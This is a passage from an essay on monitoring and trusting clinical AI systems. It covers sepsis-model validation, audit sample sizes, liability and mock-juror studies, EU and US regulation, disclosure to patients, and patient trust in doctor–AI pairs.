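Drift probably does not explain why the model in Wong and colleagues' 2021 study missed most patients with sepsis, although the finding is sometimes taken as an example of it. The researchers used data from before the pandemic, and there is no sign that the model had ever worked well at their hospital. It gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not 63 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the developer had reported 76 to 83 percent. The model issued alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays, and only about 1 in 8 of these patients had sepsis. Any hospital that used the model could have run a similar test on past patients before switching it on.

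Epic released a new version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. Local training deals with differences between hospitals, but performance can still drift afterwards.

A monitoring programme can also measure the wrong thing. In a 2024 study, Kamran and colleagues found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when they used its scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to near chance when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that audited scores from the whole stay would have concluded that the model worked well, even though its scores rarely gave doctors new information. Auditors therefore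 need to assess the scores that came early enough to help.

### A monitoring procedure, step by step

Bob's hospital wants to let its doctors stop rechecking an AI's readings of chest X-rays. In its pilot study, the AI misread 2 percent of them, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 5 percent.

The monitoring team first draws a random sample of the month's readings. The sample has to include images the system classified as healthy, for the same reason that a clinic using IDx-DR has to re-examine some negative results. If the team reviewed only cases that doctors had complained about, it would miss errors that doctors hadn't noticed.

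The team then obtains the true diagnosis for each sampled case. It could use a laboratory test for COVID-19, and for other conditions it might ask two radiologists to read the image without seeing the AI's output. Seeing the output could lead them to confirm the AI's mistakes through automation bias. The team should also wait long enough for later tests to reveal what the image did not, though waiting longer delays any warning.

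Next, the team compares the error rate with the rate from the pilot study. It has to decide beforehand how many cases it needs. With an old error rate p₀ and a new one p₁, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. Entering 0.02 and 0.05 gives about 190 cases.

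The team also has to choose how many errors will set off the alarm. In 190 cases, it would expect about 4 errors at the old rate and 9 or 10 at the new rate. The chances, calculated exactly, are as follows.

| Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarm if the rate is still 2% | Detection if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 9% | 84% |
| 8 or more | 4% | 74% |

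No threshold avoids both mistakes. Even with the alarm set at 8, a hospital that repeats the test every month has about a 38 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After a first alarm, the hospital could immediately verify another 190 cases and have doctors recheck every reading until the results are in.

Finally, the hospital has to name someone who can switch the system off and decide what doctors will do instead. At the University of Michigan, a committee had this power. Utah's contract with Doctronic lets either party end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Switching the system off does little good if the hospital no longer has enough radiologists to take over.

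For a hospital group with 5,000 readings a month, checking 190 cases means rechecking less than 4 percent of them. But the calculation assumes that errors have become more common among all patients. Suppose they have risen from 2 to 5 percent only in children, who make up 5 percent of patients. The overall rate would then rise from 2 to 2.15 percent, and the team would need about 55,000 verified cases to detect the change. Testing children separately would take only 190 verified cases, but about 3,800 patients would have to pass through the hospital to include that many children. A hospital with 500 patients a month would need nearly eight months.

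The number of patients the team needs depends heavily on how it samples. If it checks every child's X-ray, it needs 3,800 patients to include 190 children. If it checks a random tenth of all X-rays, it needs 38,000 patients to include that many children in the sample. The rise in errors would cause about 6 additional wrong readings among the 190 children in the first case, but about 57 among the 1,900 children in the second. Utah's contract requires reviews of 5 to 10 percent of renewals in the last stage, but it doesn't require reviewers to sample more renewals of the riskier drugs. Unless they do, a problem with a rarely used drug could persist for a long time.

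System-level monitoring can replace case-by-case checking only where there are enough cases to measure how well the system performs, and some groups will be too small for that. A hospital that sees 40 children a year would need almost five years to collect 190. It could pool its results with other hospitals, but the pooled results might hide a problem caused by its own scanner. Alternatively, it could have doctors continue to check every child's image.

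### How many hospitals evaluate their AI

Many hospitals that use predictive models have not checked their accuracy locally. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models.

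A federal analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures. About 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, and roughly four in five of those reported evaluating its accuracy and monitoring it after deployment. Part of the difference may come from how the two analyses counted the answers. Both relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that ran one test on one model could truthfully say it had evaluated its AI. The surveys do not show how many hospitals verify enough cases to detect a rise from 2 to 5 percent, or how many do so every year.

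A doctor therefore cannot assume that someone else is monitoring the system. If she stops reviewing its outputs in a hospital that has never tested it locally, she removes the only check on it.

### Institutions that do not deserve trust

Even a hospital that audits its systems may not deserve trust. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, move the discussion from the algorithm to the institution that uses it. They build on Hawley's commitment account of distrust, which she applied only to individuals. Hawley thought that for groups we could treat trustworthiness as reliability, but De Proost and Pozzi think her account is useful for institutions too.

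Many American hospitals used an algorithm to decide which patients should receive extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it referred Black patients considerably less often than white patients. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were, and the health system had been spending less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found them accurate. The fault was the institutions' choice to predict costs, so a monitoring team that accepted this choice would have missed it.

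De Proost and Pozzi object to a question people often ask about such cases, why Black patients don't trust medical AI. They say it treats distrust as a defect in the patients, when the hospital may have given them good reason for it. They quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who wrote that the issue is "a lack of trustworthiness on the part of the medical industry". Campaigns to raise trust would then target the wrong party. They also argue that opaque institutions can lead to testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give someone's word too little weight. For example, a hospital that relied heavily on an algorithm's estimate of pain might discount what a patient said about her own.

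Hawley had a point that we can often judge an institution by its reliability alone. If a hospital verifies 190 cases a month and publishes the results, a patient may not care whether it does this out of commitment or to please its insurers. The commitment matters more when outsiders cannot see the results. A hospital that tells its doctors to stop rechecking images because it will audit the system has committed itself to those audits. If it then quietly cancels them to save money, it has wronged the doctors and patients who depended on them, even if the system happens to keep working.

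The Utah licensing board's complaint was partly of this kind. The board had no data showing that the AI renewed prescriptions badly. It objected that officials with a duty to protect patients had not consulted it, though protecting patients was its job, and it suspected that financial motives were involved. The state denied having any financial interest and has published the contract, the letters and summaries of the results. These documents let people who distrust the state check whether it is doing what it promised, though they don't show that the AI is safe.

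### Whom the clinician is trusting

Suppose Bob stops rechecking X-rays because a team at his hospital audits the AI system every month. On the anti-monitoring account, he now trusts the system. He is still making a small effort to check how well it works if he reads the monthly audit reports carefully. He would trust it more completely, but with less justification, if he never read them.

Considering what Bob would do if the audits stopped may help show what his trust depends on. If he would start rechecking images, his willingness to leave them unchecked depends on the auditors. He relies on the system for each reading and on the auditors to tell him when to stop relying on it. If he would carry on as before, he trusts the algorithm itself and only uses the audits to justify not checking.

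The betrayal test gives a clearer answer about the people. Bob could be disappointed in the system if it misread an image, but he could reasonably feel betrayed and demand an explanation if he learned that the team had skipped its audits for six months and reported that all was well. On accounts that require good will, commitment or obligation, he trusts the auditors and only relies on the algorithm. Nickel would say he trusts the auditors through the algorithm. On the anti-monitoring account, he may trust both, because he checks neither the readings nor the audits.

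A nurse who runs the eye test in a primary care clinic, by contrast, cannot read a retinal photograph, so she could not start checking the results if the monitoring ended. She could only stop using the program and refer every patient to a specialist. Whatever she thinks of the program, she depends on the company and the regulator to tell her when to stop.

Bob's one advantage over her is that he can easily check the auditors. He can ask how many readings they verified last month, who established the true diagnoses and how many of the patients resembled his own. If they verified 40 readings, all from adults, he has little reason to leave a child's X-ray unchecked.

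## Who is responsible when no one checked the output

Suppose the auditors at Bob's hospital answer all his questions well. He leaves an X-ray unchecked, the system has misread it, and his patient loses a week of treatment. When she asks what happened, she may not be satisfied to hear that the system is wrong only 2 percent of the time. She may think a doctor should have looked at her X-ray whatever the error rate.

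### The duty to answer for a decision

Hatherley supplies most of the reasons one might give on her behalf. Like Brendan, she came to her doctor ill and dependent, so he has a duty to use his power over her for her benefit. We can turn this into an argument against giving up checks:

1. A doctor who takes on a patient accepts a duty of care towards someone vulnerable.
2. That duty includes answering for what goes wrong, by explaining the decision, admitting any fault and helping to put it right.
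3. An algorithm cannot do this, because it cannot bear obligations.
4. So some person must be in a position to answer for every decision about the patient.
5. A doctor who accepted an output without checking it is not in that position.
6. So a doctor must check every output.

Hatherley does not draw this conclusion himself. If the argument works, it applies even to a system that makes fewer mistakes than any doctor, because someone would still owe an answer to a patient harmed by a rare mistake.

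The fifth step is doubtful. Bob can't explain why the system misread the image, but he can explain to the patient why he relied on it. He can say that the hospital had measured the error rate on patients like her, that last month's audit found no change, and that nothing about her condition suggested the reading was wrong. If all this is true, he has given her an answer, and she can dispute any part of it. A doctor would have no such answer if he could say only that everyone at the hospital uses the system, or that he had glanced at the image for two seconds.

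Senior doctors are already responsible for work they delegate. A consultant who lets a capable junior doctor treat a patient alone is responsible for that decision and for how closely she supervised him. But the junior doctor can explain himself and apologise too. When the work is delegated to a program, only the people who decided to rely on it can explain and apologise, so they need better reasons for delegating than the consultant does.

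The duty of care allows doctors to leave outputs unchecked, but before they do, someone must know why this is acceptable and be prepared to defend it to a patient who was harmed as a result.

### Whether talk of trust hides the people responsible

Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy makes it harder to see who is responsible for it. He quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who writes that holding an artefact responsible for what we designed it to do would "deliberately disavow our responsibility for that design". He is replying partly to Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for its actions. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He argues that companies should be held responsible if that makes them more careful, despite some people's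 objection that it would slow progress.

Hatherley's thesis applies this worry to medicine. Responsibility for harm caused by a medical AI system is already hard to assign because so many people build, buy and use it. Clinicians may also be tempted to use the system as a "moral buffer", a technology that makes people's responsibility for their actions less clear. Hatherley argues that talk of trust adds to the problem by implying that the software has its own motives and obligations. Patients may then be reluctant to trust doctors who seem unaccountable.

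Neither author offers evidence that the word has this effect. On the anti-monitoring account, "Bob trusts the system" means that Bob has stopped checking it, which draws attention to Bob and his decision. The phrase "trustworthy AI" seems more likely to mislead, because it describes a product and leaves out who tested it, on which patients, and who is still watching it. A hospital that buys a "trustworthy" product might conclude that it has nothing left to do.

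### Who answers for which failure

If Bob did not have to check the X-ray, responsibility may lie with the people who chose, validated and monitored the system. Ryan similarly says that when an AI's decision harms someone, the developers or users have breached that person's trust by failing to put adequate procedures in place.

Who is responsible depends on what went wrong. If the manufacturer changed the software without telling the hospital, it should answer for the resulting errors. If managers cancelled the audits, they should answer for any fall in accuracy the audits would have revealed. And if the patient was struggling to breathe when Bob accepted a reading of healthy lungs, he should answer for ignoring her symptoms.

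When many people are involved, each may blame another. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who reports software updates, who verifies the sample of readings, who may switch the system off and who talks to patients after an error. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry liability insurance.

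Everyone may have done their part, and the patient's X-ray may simply be among the 2 percent that the AI was expected to misread. Then nobody is at fault, though someone still owes her an explanation and better treatment. A law that compensates patients only for negligence would give her nothing. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a 2025 paper on Romanian practice, notes that the law can also impose liability without fault, for instance for defective medical equipment. It is unclear whether an error that the hospital expected and accepted would count as a defect. If the hospital saves money by not checking, it would be fair to use some of the savings to compensate the few patients the policy harms.

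### Acting on laboratory results

Doctors already act on results they have not verified. When a laboratory reports a patient's potassium level, the doctor doesn't measure it again or ask how the analyser works, and nobody accuses her of neglect. It may seem that Bob can treat the X-ray system the same way.

Doctors can rely on laboratory results partly because other people monitor the laboratory. In the United States, federal rules require every laboratory that does more than simple tests to have a director who is responsible for its work. Staff run control samples with known values, and outside organisations send samples whose values the staff do not know. A hospital that has never tested its AI on its own patients has no comparable monitoring.

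Control samples are also more informative about an analyser than test images are about an AI. Potassium in one patient's blood is much like potassium in another's, so an analyser that measures the control sample correctly will probably measure the next patient's correctly too. Bob's system could read the same hundred test images correctly every morning while misreading images from a new scanner. So the hospital has to check readings of current patients instead, which takes longer and costs more.

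An AI output of "COVID-19" is already an interpretation, unlike a potassium level, which the doctor must still interpret. But doctors also rely on other people's interpretations. A pathologist examines tissue under a microscope and reports whether it is cancerous, and most surgeons act on the report without looking at the slide. So leaving the interpretation to someone else need not breach the duty of care.

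But a pathologist is a doctor with her own duties. The surgeon can phone her to ask how sure she is, and the patient can hold her responsible. Bob's system does similar work to the pathologist, but like the analyser, it cannot be held responsible for that work. The comparison with laboratories therefore supports Bob only if someone at the hospital does for the system what the director does for the laboratory, and has the authority to withdraw the system.

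Doctors don't accept laboratory results blindly either. A dangerously high potassium level in someone who seems well often means that blood cells burst in the sample tube, so doctors repeat the test. They question only surprising results, as Bob should.

### Blame without control

Requiring a doctor to check every output can be unfair to the doctor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame even if she had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice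 in flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused on their mistakes, although automation had helped put them in a situation they were poorly prepared for.

A doctor who has to approve an AI's readings may be in a similar position. Suppose a hospital group's system produces 5,000 readings a month, of which 100 are wrong. If the doctors who approve them catch a fifth of the errors, as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did, 80 wrong readings will go out each month, and the hospital can say that a doctor approved every one.

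Many clinicians expect to take the blame. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a colleague leaves a decision to the machine and the patient dies by suicide, it is "still the psychiatrist's fault". According to *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent of respondents to a European Society of Radiology survey expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The paper adds that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the image, so a lawyer could show what the radiologist overlooked or overruled.

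Clinicians may avoid using AI if they are held responsible for its errors. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that clinicians alone are held accountable if they harm a patient by following an AI, and also if they depart from standard protocols. They will therefore follow the AI only when it agrees with both the protocol and their own judgement, in which case it adds little. In Choudhury's survey of 265 practising American clinicians, respondents were reluctant to use AI because they did not want to take responsibility for its faults.

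A psychiatrist who has an hour to talk to a suicidal patient but accepts a program's risk score instead deserves blame if the patient dies. But when a radiologist has ten seconds for an image and misses something a competent colleague would also have missed in that time, whoever designed the check is responsible for the error. A check that doctors can't do properly gives patients little protection and leaves the doctors to take the blame. A hospital can instead give its doctors the time and information to check properly, and measure how many errors they catch, or it can drop the check and accept responsibility for doing so.

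### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following good but unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

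Participants read about Ella, who has ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. In every version, the treatment harms her. Participants imagined being jurors in a lawsuit, or medical experts if they were physicians. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

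| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought rejecting an AI's standard advice was less reasonable for a doctor than accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, they thought accepting and rejecting it were about equally reasonable.

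The differences were under one point on the scale, and every average was above the midpoint, so most participants did not condemn the doctor in any version. Participants rated a single case rather than giving a verdict on it. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the original American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. The German physicians came from academic hospitals and may have had less relevant expertise than court-appointed specialists.

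Two American experiments on radiologists come closer to Bob's situation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's defence was weaker if an AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, the jurors sided with the patient half the time. This fell to a third when they learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the proportion of its negative results that are wrong.

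In an experiment led by Bernstein, 282 mock jurors read about a patient with a suspected stroke who had a CT scan to rule out bleeding. The AI flagged a bleed but the radiologist missed it, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side against the radiologist if he had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, than if he had read it twice. Bernstein told AJMC that a second reading takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something.

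The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading didn't help this patient, though jurors may reasonably have taken it as a sign that he was careful. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to require second readings for their own legal protection, even where the time would do more good elsewhere. The finding about error rates is more encouraging for hospitals that measure their system's performance, because they can show jurors how often such errors happen. None of these experiments included a doctor who left an image unread because hospital policy allowed it, so we can't infer from them how jurors would judge Bob.

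### What the law requires

Real cases are still too rare to settle who is responsible. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts in both countries used to judge a breach mainly by what doctors customarily do, but now give more weight to what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. Bob could not defend himself just by showing that his colleagues also skip the check. The hospital's audits and error rates would be better evidence.

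*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the United Kingdom and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI, and tied liability to whoever made the final decision. That approach gives little guidance when a program makes the decision without a clinician.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary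 competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and report the problem.

Neither article requires a doctor to review every output. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so the legislators could demand case-by-case checks where they wanted them. A hospital could probably comply by monitoring the system as a whole, if the instructions for use allowed this, but the person it assigned to oversee the system would need training and authority.

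These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

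In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. It must also not analyse medical images, so Bob's system is a device however well its output is explained. The FDA kept these conditions when it revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. However, it will now generally not enforce device requirements for programs that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

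The exemption from FDA assessment depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to review the program's recommendations, not on whether they do. Doctors might therefore stop reviewing a program's recommendations even though the FDA never assessed the program because it expected doctors to review them. A hospital should be especially reluctant to give up case-by-case checking of such programs, since its own tests may be the only evidence it has of how well they work.

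### Telling patients that no doctor looked

Patients may want to know whether a doctor has checked the AI's output. DataEthics' *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* argues that telling patients about AI protects them from harm, supports their autonomy and increases trust. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that American informed consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Some states have added their own duties. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it.

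Mello, Char and Xu (2025) point out in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors seldom tell patients about automatic electrocardiogram readers, although these affect treatment. They also caution that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

Hatherley has changed his mind about whether clinicians must tell patients when they use AI to recommend treatment. In his thesis, he argued that they must, whether or not patients ask. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024), he rejects any such duty and answers four arguments for it.

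- **Risk.** If a system is dangerous enough to need a warning, the hospital should restrict it, improve it or not use it. Warning patients moves the responsibility onto them.
- **Rights.** The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse diagnosis that involves AI. Hatherley replies that hospitals would have to run parallel services with and without it.
- **Relevance to consent.** Some patients might refuse treatment if they knew about the AI. But in a homophobic society, some would refuse if they knew their doctor was gay, and he would have no duty to tell them. Doctors also don't list everything else that shapes their advice, such as half-remembered lectures.
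- **Autonomy.** Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that prolong life over those that improve its quality. A doctor who knows this can still discuss both with the patient.

Hatherley limits his conclusion to AI that supports a clinician's decision, and several of his replies depend on that limit. When no doctor has formed an opinion of the image, the AI's reading can't be treated as one of many influences on that opinion, like an old lecture. If no clinician discusses the result with the patient, nobody can correct for the values built into the system. Hatherley also distinguishes a weaker right to refuse diagnosis performed entirely by AI, and he objects only to the stronger right. The cost of parallel services would still count against the weaker right, though a clinic that uses an autonomous eye test could instead offer to refer patients to a specialist.

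His reply about risk still holds when nobody checks the output, because telling patients about a bad system does not make it safe. He also warns that clinicians, hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid accountability. Some clinicians in Choudhury's survey wanted to do this. One suggested having patients sign a waiver, and another wanted a form releasing the practitioner from responsibility for the outcome. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* says that patients rarely read or understand the forms they already sign on arrival, and that they must accept the terms or go without care at that clinic.

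Disclosure is more useful when it helps the patient notice an error. A nurse giving the eye test could say that a program reads the photographs and no doctor reviews them, that the program misses some cases of disease, and that the patient should return before her next test if her vision blurs. This takes a minute, and the patient gives up nothing. If the patient asks whether a doctor has looked at the photographs, the nurse must tell the truth. Even the law professor Glenn Cohen, who rejects a general legal duty to disclose the use of AI, thinks that a doctor who falsely denied relying on it might violate the patient's informed consent.

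## Whether trust is the right aim in medicine

A patient can ask whether a doctor has looked at her retinal photographs, but she can rarely check a program's reading of them herself. She doesn't know the program's error rate and isn't trained to read a retina. She has no choice but to depend on other people's checking, so not checking the program herself doesn't show that she trusts it. Hospitals and governments often want her to trust it more than she does, and philosophers disagree about whether they should want this.

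### What patients may lose when doctors defer

Hatherley predicts that medical AI will weaken trust between patients and doctors. He thinks this trust is valuable in itself, because a sick person has to entrust her care to someone else. He also thinks it is useful, and cites research by Hall and colleagues, who found that patients who trust their doctor are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. He makes this prediction because he thinks doctors will have to defer to AI once it outperforms them, so patients will depend on its judgement instead of the doctor's. He concludes that, because patients cannot trust an AI, they will have fewer chances of a trusting relationship in medicine, and their relationships there will be shallower.

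Doctors may have to defer to AI on some tasks, though not when they have good evidence that it is wrong. Hatherley admitted in 2020 that the evidence for AI's superiority was thin. One review searched 31,587 articles and found only 14 that compared AI and clinicians on the same test data. There is more evidence now, but most of it still comes from simulations.

Some writers expect AI to make doctors obsolete. Others expect doctors to remain because patients need empathy, but Hatherley points out that even these writers often accept that AI will take over some of a doctor's main roles. Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol, for example, write that "humans are displaced to tasks needing a human element".

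Even if doctors defer to AI, patients may not come to depend on it instead of their doctors, because a patient's trust in her doctor covers much more than the choice of a drug. That trust may even be necessary for the AI to work well. If a patient hides heavy drinking from a doctor she distrusts, the system will receive a false history and may give dangerous advice. In that case, deferring to AI would make trust between patients and doctors more useful.

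Patients' trust in doctors has also always depended partly on things other than doctors. Lancaster University's project blog *configuring ethical ai in healthcare* remarks that we trust our health to the person wearing the stethoscope, not to whoever is in the consulting room. Instruments, medical knowledge and regulators all help make that trust possible. Hatherley could reply that a doctor interprets what she hears through a stethoscope, whereas she might just pass on an AI's verdict. But general practitioners already pass on pathologists' verdicts, and patients do not seem to trust them less for it. AI differs from a pathologist in that it has no obligations to the patient.

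Hatherley's argument does support one loss of trust. If Dr Smith can no longer tell good advice about pain relief from bad, Brendan should have less confidence in her judgement on that question. His lower confidence would accurately reflect her ability, so a campaign to restore his confidence would only mislead him.

### How patients react to AI with and without a doctor

Many people share Hatherley's expectation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 57 percent thought that using AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment would make patients' personal connection with their healthcare providers worse, while 13 percent thought it would make it better. Few respondents can have had much experience of such care, so their answers are predictions.

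*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports experiments that come closer to a test. The 2,280 participants all read the same medical advice, but some believed it came from a physician, some from an AI, and some from a physician working with an AI. When participants believed an AI was involved, with or without a physician, they rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

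This supports the prediction that patients will have less trust in doctors who use AI, but not Hatherley's explanation of it. Only the label on the advice differed, so trust fell without the advice getting worse or a doctor giving up her judgement. The participants were also judging an unnamed source in an invented scenario, so the results may not apply to someone like Brendan, who has known his doctor for 15 years.

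Patients who accept AI often still want a doctor in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch et al., 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 58 percent had a positive view of AI in healthcare, but 73 percent preferred physician-led decisions even if they were slightly less accurate.

A patient is entitled to make that exchange, just as she may choose a familiar local surgeon over a slightly better one elsewhere. But the survey doesn't show how much accuracy patients would give up. Someone who accepts one extra error in a thousand might not accept fifty. A hospital that wants to act on this preference would have to measure how its doctors' involvement changes the results, and tell patients what it finds.

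Stated trust varies for reasons that have little to do with any particular system. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI. Respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Everett and colleagues also cite a review that put average trust in AI at about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. People in different countries may answer such questions differently or have different systems in mind. A health ministry that reached a trust target of 80 could not conclude from this that its hospitals' systems were good.

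Surveys also predict behaviour poorly. In one preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, participants said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but they changed their judgements to about the same extent after advice from either. Patients who say in a survey that they distrust medical AI might still follow its advice.

### Trusting the doctor and the AI together

Ferrario and Loi argue that patients are usually asked to trust an algorithm together with the clinician who decides what to do with its output. Patients therefore need to know how reliable the two are together. The same algorithm can merit more confidence when the clinician overrules it only on good evidence than when she overrules it whenever she feels sure.

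Ferrario and Loi apply the anti-monitoring account to the pair made up of an AI and the doctor who uses it. A patient trusts the pair if she believes it is reliable and therefore checks it less, for example by not seeking a second opinion. One good reason to believe this would be that her doctor questions the AI when its output looks doubtful. This seems paradoxical, because the public can then trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust the AI completely. Ferrario and Loi answer that there is no contradiction, because the patient's relationship to the pair is separate from the doctor's relationship to the AI. The patient can stop checking the pair because the doctor keeps checking the AI.

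This works only if the doctor's doubts improve the results. In several of the experiments described earlier, doctors followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. A patient whose doctor does this would be better off if the doctor trusted the AI more. The paradox therefore describes well only those pairs of doctor and AI in which the doctor can tell which outputs to question.

Patients also have little evidence about how reliable their doctor and the AI are together. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that nobody can yet test a particular doctor and AI as a pair on large amounts of data. They think hospitals would be unlikely to show patients the results anyway, because a bad result would stigmatise both the doctor and the hospital. They suggest that patients could treat the AI's explainability as a rough sign of the pair's reliability, since a doctor who understands an AI better may catch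 more of its errors. This sign is weak, because explanations sometimes make people more confident in wrong recommendations.

Measuring each pair would be slow, because a doctor with 25 readings a month would need nearly eight months to supply the 190 verified cases in the earlier calculation. A hospital could instead publish the combined results of all its doctors who use a system. This would protect individual doctors from stigma and give patients evidence, although a good average could hide one doctor who did badly.

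Ferrario and Loi also raise the possibility of new institutions that would audit AI-user pairs, but they wonder whether such controls are compatible with high public trust. The worry comes from O'Neill's warning that controls express a lack of trust. But the auditors would check on the patient's behalf, so she would have less reason to check for herself, just as people who know that restaurants are inspected have less reason to ask to see the kitchen.

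The AI-user pair resolves only part of Hatherley's worry. Ferrario and Loi judge the pair by its reliability, and a reliable pair could still contain a doctor who doesn't care about her patients. But the doctor is at least capable of caring, so Brendan can rely on the pair to choose the right drug and trust Dr Smith, in Hatherley's sense, to use the AI for his benefit. A patient in a clinic with an autonomous eye test has no such doctor at the point of care. If she trusts anyone, it has to be the people who chose the program and monitor it.

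### People who ask a chatbot

Many people now take medical questions to a chatbot with no clinician involved. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Some are checking what a doctor has told them, and so are using the chatbot to monitor the doctor. Others ask the chatbot first, or have no doctor to ask.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what condition the patient might have and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a general practitioner. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they would normally choose.

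| | Model given the whole scenario | Participants using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The participants who used a model did no better than the control group, partly because they often gave the model incomplete information and didn't always pick out the right suggestion from its answers. The patient and chatbot together did far worse than the chatbot alone. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. To show this, a company would have to test its model with ordinary people, not just on complete written cases.

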